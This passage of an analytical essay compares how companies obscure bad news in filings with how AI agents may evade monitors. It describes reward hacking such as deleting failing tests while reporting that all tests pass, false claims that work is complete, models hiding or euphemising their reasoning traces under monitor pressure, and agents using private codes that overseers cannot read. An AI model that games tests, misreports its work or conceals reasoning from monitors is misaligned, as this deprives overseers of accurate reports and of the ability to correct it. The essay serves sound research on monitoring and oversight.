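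The stable refusal rate doesn't show that the measure would still work if managers adapted to it, since they had little reason to care about a score that nobody was using. They could easily lower it by talking at length about something related. A list of phrases would miss an answer like "We have a very broad customer base, and we're excited about the valve pipeline," because it contains no refusal. A human analyst might notice the evasion and can ask again. Live questions are probably useful more because analysts can follow up than because software can count refusals.

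Rehearsal also makes questioning less effective. But in a study by Huang's group at Binghamton, answers remained distinct while prepared presentations became more alike. This is modest evidence that live answers carry information that scripts have lost.

### Figures, audits and lawsuits

Managers can reword a paragraph in a minute, but changing a profit figure takes more effort, and an auditor may object. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that a signal separates good companies from bad ones only if it is harder for the bad ones to send. Cheerful text is about equally easy for any company to write. Figures are harder to fake, which may be why figures alone did slightly better than text in the strictest fraud tests.

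The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made false accounts riskier for the executives who certify them, so it provides a rough test of how managers adapt. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that manipulation of accounting estimates increased steadily until 2002 and then declined. Manipulation through real business decisions had been declining before the Act but increased after it.

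Under the old method, Aldine could raise its profit by assuming that its machines would last longer. Under the new one, it might offer customers a discount to order in December instead of January, or postpone repairs until next year. The profit it reports is then correct, so an auditor has nothing to object to, but managers have used accurate numbers to make the business look better than it is, much as obfuscation does with words. This also costs shareholders more than creative accounting, because the company actually loses money on the discounts and the broken machines.

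The law therefore seems to have reduced the practice it targeted, even though the people it was meant to restrain still had a motive for it. This is the clearest case in the corporate record of a countermeasure that held up against such people. But Enron and other scandals also made investors and auditors more watchful in the same years, so we can't attribute all of the decline to the law.

Audits cover less than many investors assume. An auditor tests the financial statements but only reads the MD&A to check that it does not contradict them. Aldine's sentence about "the conclusion of an arrangement with a counterparty" would pass that check. Auditors are also not the only people who expose false accounts. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how alleged frauds at large US companies came to light, and found that auditors had exposed only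 about one in ten, fewer than employees had.

Legal liability affects wording as well as figures. Cao and co-authors found that companies in industries with many lawsuits softened their language less. But liability can also make text less informative. US law protects some forecasts from lawsuits if the company attaches meaningful warnings, and courts have held that boilerplate is not enough, but lawyers still use a lot of it. McClane suspects that fear of the new rules after 2002 contributed to the return of copied language, because wording that other law firms had already vetted felt safer. Liability may therefore discourage a company from describing a cancelled contract as postponed, but encourage it to surround the news with many standard warnings.

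Tagging attaches a standard label to each figure, so software can find a write-down even if the company puts it on page 60. Elizabeth Blankespoor, an accounting researcher, found in a 2019 study that companies included more figures in the notes to their accounts after the SEC required detailed tagging there. This response to the rule helped readers. But tags don't help software find facts that a company states only in words, and companies can create their own labels for unusual items, which makes comparison harder.

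The newest cross-checks compare what companies say about AI with what they do. Wen and Guo's *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes a program that checks Chinese companies' AI claims against images, videos, patents, hiring and computing equipment. The program reached an AUC of 0.92, far above any of the text-based fraud detectors. The principle is sound, because hiring engineers costs a company much more than claiming to be an AI leader.

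The result is less convincing because the program may partly be reproducing the rule used to create its labels. To find likely offenders, Wen and Guo first selected companies that talked about AI a great deal but invested little in it, and experts then reviewed a sample of these. The program's inputs include similar information about investment. Most of the regulators' enforcement cases, a more independent check, matched the labels, but that does not remove the overlap. The study is better evidence that such comparisons are feasible than that they work as well as the score suggests.

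### Better readers

Loughran and McDonald decided against a word list based on price reactions because managers could learn to avoid the words on it. García, Hu and Rohrer (2022) built one anyway in *The colour of finance words*. Their program identified words and two-word phrases that went with rising or falling share prices around 85,530 earnings calls, and kept a few hundred whose link to prices was stable across periods and industries.

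Some results would surprise a human reader. "Issues" was very negative and "momentum" very positive, though neither is on Loughran and McDonald's lists. "Confident", which is on their positive list, carried no weight, perhaps because managers say it however their company is doing. Phrases helped separate different uses of the same word, such as "solid demand" and "soft demand", or "best quarter" and "best estimate".

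The learned words also explained more of the price reaction to earnings calls that were not used to train the program. Basic facts about the company explained 1.7 percent of the variation. Adding the words found only on Loughran and McDonald's lists raised this to 2.1 percent, and adding those found only on the learned lists raised it to 4.6 percent, which still left over 95 percent unexplained. The learned lists also did better on 10-Ks and newspaper articles, so their advantage did not come only from language specific to earnings calls.

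The calls date from 2006 to 2020, so no manager could have consulted the finished lists. García and colleagues have since published the lists and their code, and managers can easily avoid the words on a short public list. Unlike a list made by hand, however, this one can be updated by anyone who reruns the code. If managers start to say "measured demand" instead of "soft demand", share prices should begin to fall when they say it, and the next version of the list will include it. Prices would then give the program the kind of feedback that helped people in the laboratory recognise that silence meant bad news. But the list can improve only as fast as investors recognise the new phrase, and nobody has tested the method against managers who were using the list to edit their scripts.

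Costello and colleagues built a reader that looks for unexpected text instead of negative text. They trained a language model from scratch on company filings from before 2007, then trained a separate copy further on each company's own filings. Whenever a new filing arrived, the company's model estimated the probability p of each word, given the words before it. The information in a word is then

information = −log p

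so that less probable words count for more. Suppose that after "Our largest customer", Aldine's model gives "renewed" a probability of one in four and "cancelled" a probability of one in 1,024. With logarithms to base 2, "renewed" carries 2 bits of information and "cancelled" carries 10. The change that left the cosine similarity at 0.875 is now the most conspicuous word in the sentence. Swapping it for a harmless synonym might not help, because a rare synonym is surprising too.

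Costello and colleagues applied the method to nearly 278,000 filings by 500 companies from 2007 onwards. They found much of the new information in exhibits, such as contracts, and in the reports that companies must file when something important happens. Share prices moved more on days when companies filed these reports than on other days, by 18 percent of the average daily move for the least surprising tenth of the reports and 99 percent for the most surprising tenth. Investors who read only annual and quarterly reports would therefore miss much of the news, or mistake old news for new.

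This is a promising way to find a buried sentence, since the score doesn't depend on whether the news sounds bad. But the companies in the study didn't know anyone would measure their text this way. If Aldine knew, it could warn every year that its largest customer might leave, so that news of the actual departure would look more like its usual text. It could also add something new but harmless, such as two pages on new valves. Those pages would be surprising too, and the reader would have to work out which surprise mattered.

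A third approach is to have a chatbot summarise the report and treat whatever it leaves out as padding. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev proposed this in *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), which has been widely cited. The paper later carried a notice that its data, methods and conclusions were under re-evaluation, and the preprint server arXiv has listed it as withdrawn since October 2025. Its findings should not count as evidence unless a corrected version appears.

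| Countermeasure | Evidence | Known ways it weakens | After writers could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English rule | Better style from 1998 to 2000, with little sign that investors learned more | Longer documents, long lists of minor risks, weak enforcement | Faded |
| Guidance against boilerplate in the MD&A | Copying rose after 2003 | Lawyers prefer wording that others have vetted | Failed |
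| Comparison with last year's report | Large changes predicted poor returns and earnings up to 2014 | Tiny edits, or rewriting everything each year | Never tested against adaptation |
| Live questions | Managers decline about 11 percent of questions, often to protect plans from competitors | Rehearsal and long, irrelevant answers | Never tested against adaptation |
| Audited figures backed by liability | Accounting manipulation fell after 2002 | Managers change real decisions instead, and lawyers add boilerplate | Held up against false accounting, but managers switched methods |
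| Tagged data | Companies gave more figures in their notes | Custom labels, and facts stated only in words | Helped at first, with the longer term unclear |
| Word lists learned from share prices | Explained price reactions better than lists made by hand | Managers can avoid published words until the list is updated | Never tested against adaptation |
| Models that measure unexpected text | More surprising filings moved share prices more | Repeated warnings and harmless novelties | Never tested against adaptation |

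## Where the comparison between companies and AI agents holds and fails

The corporate record is a guide to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by using software tools, only if the agents are in a similar position to managers. That depends on four premises:

1. The writer gains if the reader misses something.
2. The writer controls the wording.
3. The writer can learn what the reader reacts to.
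4. Changing the wording costs less than changing the conduct.

All four premises are true of Aldine's managers. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to repair a program that fails one of its 50 tests. The agent can't find the fault, so it deletes the test and reports, "All tests in the suite now pass." This is true, and a busy reader will take it for good news. The agent will also have written a reasoning trace while it worked, and it may pass the work to a second agent with a short message. The premises fit the report, the trace and the message to different degrees.

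| Premise | Report to the user | Message to another agent | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer gains if the reader misses something | Yes, if training rewards apparent success | If the agents' goals conflict, or an overseer might step in | Only if a monitor's verdict has consequences |
| The writer controls the wording | Yes | Yes, and agents may even change the language | Very little so far |
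| The writer can learn what the reader reacts to | Yes, in training | Yes, in training or over repeated dealings | Only if reactions to the trace leak into training |
| Wording is cheaper to change than conduct | Usually | Usually | Not if the task requires written reasoning |

### Reward in place of pay

Managers hide bad news partly because their pay depends on the share price. AI agents own no shares, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes two legal scholars who point out that robots don't necessarily care about money. The nearest equivalent to pay is reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to produce more attempts like the high-scoring ones. If the model deletes a test without saying so and the scorer overlooks it, the model becomes more likely to delete tests and not disclose it.

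Suppose the model makes 100 attempts at the repair. In 80 it deletes the test and its trace mentions the deletion, in 10 it deletes the test without comment, and in 10 it finds the real fault. The developer then withholds the reward whenever a monitor finds a mention of deleting tests. Only 20 attempts still earn a reward, and half of them are silent deletions. On a harder task, where 10 attempts in 100 are silent deletions and only one finds the fault, silent deletions make up 10 of the 11 rewarded attempts. Further training will make silent deletions more common, even though the model never planned to evade the monitor.

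Some AI researchers therefore define deception by its effects. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows its definition from research on animals, which can mislead others whether or not they intend to. *AI Deception* (2025) counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs that lead the receiver to act in the sender's favour.

AI agents are more likely than managers to become evasive when their text is scored during training, because training can produce evasion without anyone deciding to hide anything. Without that scoring, they are less likely to do so, since training only reinforces behavior that has already earned a reward, while a manager can decide to hide bad news the first time it comes up. This difference may shrink as models improve. *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* (Korbak,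 Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that future models may deliberately hide their reasoning once they know that someone is monitoring it.

A misleading report may also be a plain mistake. Kolt argues that the usual problem with human agents is motivation, but that with AI agents it is often competence. One user quoted in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise, and it may just have lost track. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of motive by comparing what an agent reports with the record of what it did. The test checks whether an agent that skipped some files admitted this, left it out or claimed to have read everything. An admission at the bottom of a long report would apparently still count, so the test detects lies and omissions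 but not obfuscation.

Two agents that work for the same company have little reason to mislead each other, so the reader who might miss something is the person overseeing them. Agents that work for different companies are more like Aldine and its investors. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to secure an agreement by claiming to have completed a job.

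If developers reward only correct answers, a model gains nothing by making its reasoning trace look innocent. Korbak and colleagues note that the trace may then reveal an intention to misbehave that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. Once a monitor can block an action or reduce the reward, the model can gain by making its trace look innocent, as a company can gain by obscuring bad news.

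### Text that the writer needs

An agent can phrase its report to a user as freely as a manager can phrase an MD&A. Messages between agents could become more opaque than any 10-K, because agents don't have to write to each other in a language that people know, as managers do for investors. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) cites research in which groups of AI agents developed private codes that worked well for them but that researchers could not reliably translate. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) considers agents that exchange internal numerical states instead of text, so a text monitor would have nothing to read.

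Models have much less control over their reasoning traces than companies have over their reports. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that no current frontier model complied more than about 15 percent of the time when told to avoid certain words in its traces or to follow similar instructions. OpenAI does not know why, or whether this will last.

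A model may also need its trace to think, whereas Aldine's managers don't need to write an MD&A to know that they have lost a customer. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only as text that the model has written. The model therefore has to write out a long chain of steps in its trace when each step depends on the one before, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

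A model is less likely to evade a monitor when the misconduct takes a lot of reasoning, because it might fail at the task if it left out the incriminating steps. But some misconduct, such as deleting a test, takes very little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between tasks on which a model has to think aloud and tasks on which it only tends to, and training could remove the tendency. They also warn that a model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning, or use words with meanings that nobody else can decode.

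Researchers have begun to measure how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an intermediate step that people can interpret. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that its version of the measure has grown slowly in openly available models in recent years. Models' need to write down long reasoning, which lets monitors read it, has therefore weakened only gradually so far, but a new design that lets models reason at length without text could remove that need in a single model generation.

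### What leaks from the reader to the writer

Managers learn slowly which wording works, because they publish only a few reports a year and share prices move for many other reasons. A model in training can get a score on every attempt. When that score depends on the text, the model should adapt much faster than companies did to the negative word list.

Developers can prevent this by keeping the monitor out of training. Company regulators have no equivalent option, because managers remember the comment letters they received in earlier years. But secrecy tends to fail. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) point out in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* that people learn about a secret scoring rule from the decisions they see it produce. Information about a monitor can also leak to AI models in at least three other ways.

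Developers sometimes expose a model's reasoning traces to graders by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how AI graders saw traces during parts of OpenAI's training, including 1.5 percent of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that this probably had little effect on how well the traces can be monitored, and the reviewer mostly agreed. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8 percent of training episodes for several models.

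The reviewer still worries about things that models rarely write. Suppose one in 1,000 of the affected traces mentioned a dangerous goal, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 15 attempts in every million, too few to change any average that OpenAI reported, but training on such a scale might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed something of this kind at roughly 3 percent.

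*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that training on answers can also affect traces, even if the grader never sees the traces. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking traces too. Second, because the trace comes before the answer, a safe-looking trace may make a safe-looking answer more likely, in which case rewarding the answer also reinforces the trace.

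Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers may also end up selecting for models whose traces a monitor does not flag, if they use that monitor to find flaws in their training tasks and then train again. Publishing the traces could have a similar effect, because embarrassing ones would put pressure on the company to tidy them up. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum does not recommend publishing traces, whereas 10-Ks are written to be published.

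### Cheap words and no courts

Rewording a report has always been easier than improving a business, and Wen and Guo argue that generative AI has made an impressive technology story almost as easy to produce without the technology as with it. An AI agent can also reword what it writes with almost no effort, while behaving better may require solving a problem it cannot solve.

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models the choice between faking a good score and earning one. Suppose cheating adds 0 to 10 points to an exam score and studying adds 0 to 20, with every amount in each range equally likely. The burden of cheating equals a tenth of the value of a pass, and the burden of studying equals three-tenths. Students less than 4 points short of a pass do best by cheating, those 4 to 14 points short by studying, and the rest by doing nothing. Raising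 the pass mark by 4 points would make the first group study instead, but it would lead some students who would have passed honestly to cheat.

Cheating in the exam example can close only small gaps, but an agent's report that "All tests pass" can hide one deleted test or forty if the user checks nothing else. In this model, users who rely on the report alone therefore remove a weak performer's main reason to improve.

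Managers also have to consider the courts, so they have a strong reason to prefer a true but obscure sentence to a false one. Reid and colleagues write that an AI, by contrast, is "not sanctionable". Kolt explains that fines and prison are unlikely to deter agents that don't value money or freedom. Kolt also cites a philosopher's warning that agents that did care about their own resources would have the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to resolve. Reputation can deter an agent only if the agent keeps the same identity, because otherwise it can start again under a new name.

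AI agents face no personal penalties, which makes them more likely to evade monitors and probably changes how they do it. An agent has no legal reason to obscure bad news rather than lie about it. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, more than half of the incomplete reviews came with an outright false claim that they were complete. We may therefore learn more from the research on company reports about how agents choose their words than about how often they lie. Developers can partly substitute for the courts by penalising lies in training, and they have reputations and assets of their own to lose.

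### Rerunning the writer

Researchers who study company filings have to guess what an honest report would have looked like. They can't observe, for example, what Aldine's chief executive would have written if the customer had stayed. Developers can come very close to observing this with a model by giving it the same task a thousand times, changing one fact and comparing the results. They can produce hundreds of honest reports this way. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, includes interventions of this kind among its three types of test.

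Developers can also look inside the model, which auditors cannot do with a manager. *MCAIR* (2026), for example, uses a model's internal representations to monitor for reports that falsely claim a task is complete.

These powers make evasion less likely to succeed and give developers a chance to train it out before release. They are weaker if models behave differently during tests. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) found that AI traders communicated differently when told they were in an experiment. The powers also belong mainly to developers. A user who receives one report from one agent is in little better a position than a small shareholder reading a 10-K, although the user can often check the files.

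### Five predictions

If the premises hold, the corporate record implies five things about monitored AI text. Each could turn out to be wrong.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Known surface cues lose their value first | A list of suspicious phrases stays accurate for as long as a monitor that also checks the agent's actions |
| Pressure on wording changes wording more than conduct | Misconduct falls by as large a proportion as open mentions of it |
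| Evasion rises with its payoff and falls with its cost | Evasion stays equally common when experimenters vary the payoff or the cost |
| Honest complexity causes false alarms | On equally hard tasks, traces that are hard to read nearly always go with misconduct |
| Checks against independent facts outlast checks on style | Both kinds of check lose accuracy equally fast under the same training pressure |

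Companies with many machine readers used fewer of the listed negative words, such as "declined". The AI equivalent is a phrase like "Let's hack", which Korbak and colleagues report finding in traces. The first prediction is that training against such phrases should remove them quickly, because a model can drop them without changing anything else it does. But the phrases would also disappear if the misconduct stopped, so a fair test needs a separate record of what the model did.

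Testing the second prediction requires the same record. In the example of the deleted test, penalising the trace removes every open mention of deletion from the rewarded attempts and cuts deletions from 90 percent of all attempts to 50 percent of the rewarded ones. On the harder task, deletions fall only from 99 to 91 percent. If this reasoning is right, a trace monitor used in training should improve conduct least on the tasks that models find hardest. The reasoning also implies that such a monitor can reduce misconduct somewhat, so a fall in misconduct alone would not refute the prediction.

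Companies showed stronger signs of obfuscation where managers had more to gain from it and less to fear. A model's gain is the extra reward it gets if the reader misses something, and its loss comes mostly from leaving out reasoning it needs. The AI traders were most guarded in the first round and apparently more candid in the last, when candour could no longer hurt their profits, but *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cautions that they may only have been reacting to the number of the round. Experimenters should vary the reward in training as well as the stakes described in the prompt, because a training reward may change a model's behaviour even if a promised bonus does not.

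Reasoning traces, like company reports, can be hard to read without hiding anything. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that some models mix random words and foreign characters into their reasoning and then give a coherent answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026) argue in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that this can happen because training that rewards only the final answer does nothing to keep the trace close to ordinary English. They found that the language drifts most when a model has to learn a kind of reasoning it could not already do. A monitor that treats strange language as a sign of evasion would therefore raise most of its false alarms on new and difficult tasks, where people most want to know what the model is doing.

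Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting the drift limits the reward a model can earn. They conclude that at the frontier, traces cannot become easier to monitor without harming performance, but the proof supports a weaker conclusion because their measure of drift includes the answers as well as the trace. A model that always answers correctly where people often go wrong has therefore drifted a long way, even if its trace is easy to follow.

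Kleinberg and Raghavan's model helps explain the fifth prediction. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to a student's test mark and 2 to her homework mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to only one of them. If the teacher counts only the test, cheating raises her mark faster. If the teacher adds the two marks together, study adds 4 points an hour and cheating adds 3. Independent checks work the same way, because one honest piece of work satisfies all of them, while a cheat has to fake each one separately. They stop working if faking becomes too easy. If an hour of cheating added 5 points, no weighting of the two marks would make study the better choice.

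An agent can pass a style check on its report by changing only the wording. Comparing the report with the files, the original tests and a log that the agent cannot edit should be more reliable. But managers responded to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by switching methods, and agents may do the same. Smyth and colleagues count a file as covered if the agent has seen a single line that appears in no other file. This rule is generous to agents that don't know about it, but an agent trained against it could learn to open every file, read one line of each and truthfully report that it had looked at them all.

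## What tests on AI models show about monitored reasoning

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model trained to pass a monitor that checked its reasoning cheated somewhat less, but the monitor detected almost none of the remaining cheating. Later studies found that a model's reasoning can become less informative even when nobody rewards or penalises it, and that some kinds of training can make it more informative again.

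### Putting the monitor's verdict in the reward

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), first measured how much a reasoning trace helps a monitor. They studied an advanced model while OpenAI was training it on programming tasks, rewarding it when its program passed a set of tests. The model found two general ways to cheat: ending the run before all the tests had finished, and skipping tests. Both left recognisable commands in the code, so the researchers could count the cases afterwards with a text search.

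The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one it was checking. It caught 60 percent of these cheats when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95 percent when it also saw the trace. The trace helped most with the early exits, raising the share caught from 40 to 93 percent. False alarms were only slightly more common with the trace, and some may have been correct reports of other kinds of cheating.

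In a second experiment, a less advanced model had to repair programs that failed some of their tests. The researchers made the tests editable but instructed the model not to edit them. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones, so they could detect cheating without relying on the model's reasoning trace.

A model rewarded only for passing tests cheated more as training went on, but it wrote openly about doing so. By the middle of training, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning trace caught nearly every case. A second model was then trained to avoid triggering the monitor as well as to pass the tests. It produced more honest solutions than the first and cheated less, but it still cheated fairly often, and by then the monitor caught almost none of it.

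Baker and colleagues compared the penalty with using the monitor only as a filter. In the filtered setup, a model trained without the penalty made up to 32 attempts, stopping when the monitor accepted one. Early in training, the penalised model produced honest solutions more often than the filtered one, without cheating more. About a quarter of the way through, cheating by the penalised model rose quickly, while the filter still let little through. By the middle of training, however, the filtered model often used all 32 attempts without producing an acceptable solution.

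A developer who could measure cheating directly could stop training before the cheating became hidden. Outside experiments, developers rarely have such a measure, and one who relied on the monitor would see only that its warnings had almost stopped. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against applying training pressure to the reasoning trace, even if the resulting model is slightly weaker or more expensive, a tradeoff they call the monitorability tax.

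The cheating in this experiment was simple, and anyone who looked at the edited tests would have found it. More complicated misconduct may require reasoning that the model can't leave out. The experiment is better evidence about monitors that read only the trace than about those that also check what the model did.

### Less informative traces without a penalty

Leaving the monitor's judgment out of the reward does not fully protect the reasoning trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* described two ways in which training on answers alone can still obscure traces, and tested a remedy for each. Compared with ordinary training, the remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance, without trading one for the other. If that holds for larger models, developers can avoid at least some of the loss in performance that comes with keeping traces monitorable.

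Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, asked what a trace must contain before any monitor can benefit from it. Let X be the task, Z the trace, O the answer and Y the property that the monitor looks for, such as cheating. The information that the trace contains about the answer then has two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

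The first term on the right is information about the property, and the second is information about the rest of the answer. Suppose an agent is equally likely to cheat or not, and equally likely to name a variable "total" or "sum" whether or not it cheats. If its trace mentions only the name, the trace contains one bit of information about the answer and none about the cheating.

A trace can therefore be closely connected to the answer and still be useless to the monitor. Reading it can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)), where I(Y; Z | X) is the information the trace adds about cheating, measured in nats. If the trace adds 0.005 nats, for example, accuracy rises by no more than 10 percentage points. A model that has to reason in writing may thus not reveal its misconduct, because the steps it needs to write down may contain little information about it.

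A real monitor can also fail when the trace contains the information it needs. It may not understand the trace, or it may understand what the model did but misjudge whether that counts as misconduct. Anwar and colleagues expect misjudgement to be the larger problem with current models. Similarly, the readers in the secret-number experiment had every number in front of them and still got the total wrong.

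To see how training affects this information, Anwar and colleagues gave small models three tasks with built-in loopholes. In the programming task, the code had to pass two tests the model could see, and a hidden third test showed whether the code solved the problem properly. In the mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number as correct. In the third task, the model had to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the checker accepted anything with valid syntax, even if meaningless.

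In the mathematics and translation tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the reward depended only on the checker. The traces read like real attempts to solve the problem, but the answers exploited the loophole. Adding a penalty from the monitor made the traces less informative in all three tasks. In the programming task, the penalised model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then resumed cheating, and the monitor missed most of it.

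These results show that a model's trace can come to look innocent even when the model is rewarded only for its answers and so, in theory, gains nothing by making it look that way. This can happen because nothing in the reward keeps the trace consistent with the answer. The mathematics task may exaggerate the problem because its instructions hinted at the loophole, and a model that already knows about a loophole needs no written reasoning to use it.

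Other work suggests that monitors work best when the model has to use the important fact in its reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark on which monitors did better when an added condition shaped the steps leading to the final answer than when a planted hint mainly affected the answer itself.

The closest parallel to the 2011 publication of the negative word list is a study by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels. They found that models may conceal more after being taught that a monitor reads their reasoning, although this teaching was more concentrated than anything a model would normally encounter in training.

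### Training for informative traces

If training can make a trace less informative, it may also be able to make it more informative. Anwar and colleagues had each model attempt a task 16 times and gave every attempt an extra reward, which in simplified form is

extra reward = log p(answer | its own trace) − log (average of p(answer | trace) over all 16 traces)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer after reading a trace. If an attempt's own trace makes its answer 80 percent likely and the 16 traces make it 20 percent likely on average, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. If a cheating attempt comes with a trace that would fit an honest attempt equally well, the reward is close to zero. The method doesn't require anyone to label which attempts were cheating.

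With this extra reward, the monitor's accuracy stayed high in the programming and mathematics tasks even though the monitor also penalised the models. Cheating stopped in the programming task, never started in the mathematics task, and became less common in the translation task.

Anwar and colleagues also had another AI model grade the finished traces from 0 to 4, for how easily a person could follow them (legibility) and for how fully they explained the answer (coverage). The grades for coverage were:

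| Reward during training | Programming | Mathematics | Translation into Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Task and monitor | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Task, monitor and informative traces | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Legibility was at least 3.9 in every case, so even the least informative traces were almost perfectly easy to read. A readability score would not have revealed the problem, just as the Fog index can fail to reveal bad news in a company report. In the programming and mathematics tasks, coverage grades rose when the reward included the monitor's verdict, although the monitor was becoming less accurate. The grader seems to have given credit for traces that only looked complete.

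It is unclear whether this training reduces accuracy. On a set of difficult science questions, a larger model got 81.6 percent right after training for informative traces and 91.4 percent after ordinary training. When the instructions explained how the extra reward worked, the figures were 90.0 and 89.8 percent, so the first gap may reflect the particular runs more than the method. The explanation could also have encouraged the model to game the reward, but the model openly tried to do so in only about 1 percent of attempts, and its average reward hardly changed.

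*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a similar result from a different training method. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it, including some that had lost it through direct pressure from a monitor. It also improved monitoring of undamaged models. Both studies support training a trace to inform the monitor, which is different from training it to satisfy the monitor. But this training still puts pressure on the trace, and a model could learn to exploit any flaw in the measure of informativeness.

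### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Most of these experiments used small models and deliberate loopholes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers one of the most capable models on the market and reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's traces, compared with earlier models.

OpenAI used a set of tests in which a second model reads about what Astra did and answers a question about it. Some questions ask whether a hint or another planted change influenced the answer. Others ask which steps the model took or whether its work has a particular property, such as cheating. The score, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it, is a simple product:

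score = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, whereas on AuditFraudBench it would have scored 100 percent.

Averaged over the tests, Astra's traces scored lower than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less. Its traces were often short or nearly empty, and they left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Among longer traces of equal length, the gap mostly closed, but it remained in two tests where a planted change influenced Astra's answers and its traces justified them as if it had reached them independently.

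In one coding test, Astra also described its workarounds in milder terms than its predecessor, which more openly called them ways around the rules. OpenAI calls Astra's wording mildly euphemistic and does not think it is necessarily deliberate. Some companies similarly replaced "declined" with "were lower", except that, as far as OpenAI can tell, nobody had penalised Astra for the blunter phrase.

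Most of the decline is closer to silence than to obfuscation. Grossman's buyers would treat an empty trace as a bad sign, but a monitor that did the same would raise many false alarms, because a capable model also writes little when a task is easy. Aldine can't stay silent, because it has to file an MD&A every year.

Astra's actions became easier to monitor. In two tests this was a real improvement, because its final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In another, Astra scored better only because it hid a violation less well than its predecessor did. A monitor that had access to both traces and actions, the kind OpenAI uses in practice, generally did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

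Astra can also control its traces much better. OpenAI had earlier found that no frontier model followed instructions about its trace more than about 15 percent of the time, but this no longer holds. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Control gives a model the means to conceal its reasoning, but it does not show that the model does so. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instructions and monitoring tests used.

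OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's traces, and it is still investigating what caused the increase in control. The model's ability to work without written reasoning increased as well. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can handle tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could. A model that depends less on its trace needs to reveal less in it, whatever the developer rewards.

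OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests showed better conduct. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's own staff, the company's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misconduct, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is harder to monitor, so the true improvement may be smaller. But weaker monitoring probably doesn't account for most of the difference, because serious misconduct here meant acts like deleting data without permission, which a monitor can often recognise from the actions alone.

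At such low rates, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong, as with the fraud detectors. A monitor that catches 95 percent of serious misconduct and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent tasks has an excellent monitorability score of 0.94. But if 60 in every 100,000 tasks involve serious misconduct, which is close to the rate at which OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra, only about 5 percent of its flags will be right.

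### Keeping rewards off the trace

Baker and colleagues provide the best evidence for keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward, because they trained models with and without a penalty based on that verdict and measured cheating separately. The unpenalized model cheated more, but its cheating was visible. Anwar and colleagues found that the penalty made traces less informative in all three of their tasks. But their other results, together with Astra's, show that a developer can keep the verdict out of the reward and still lose much of what the trace revealed.

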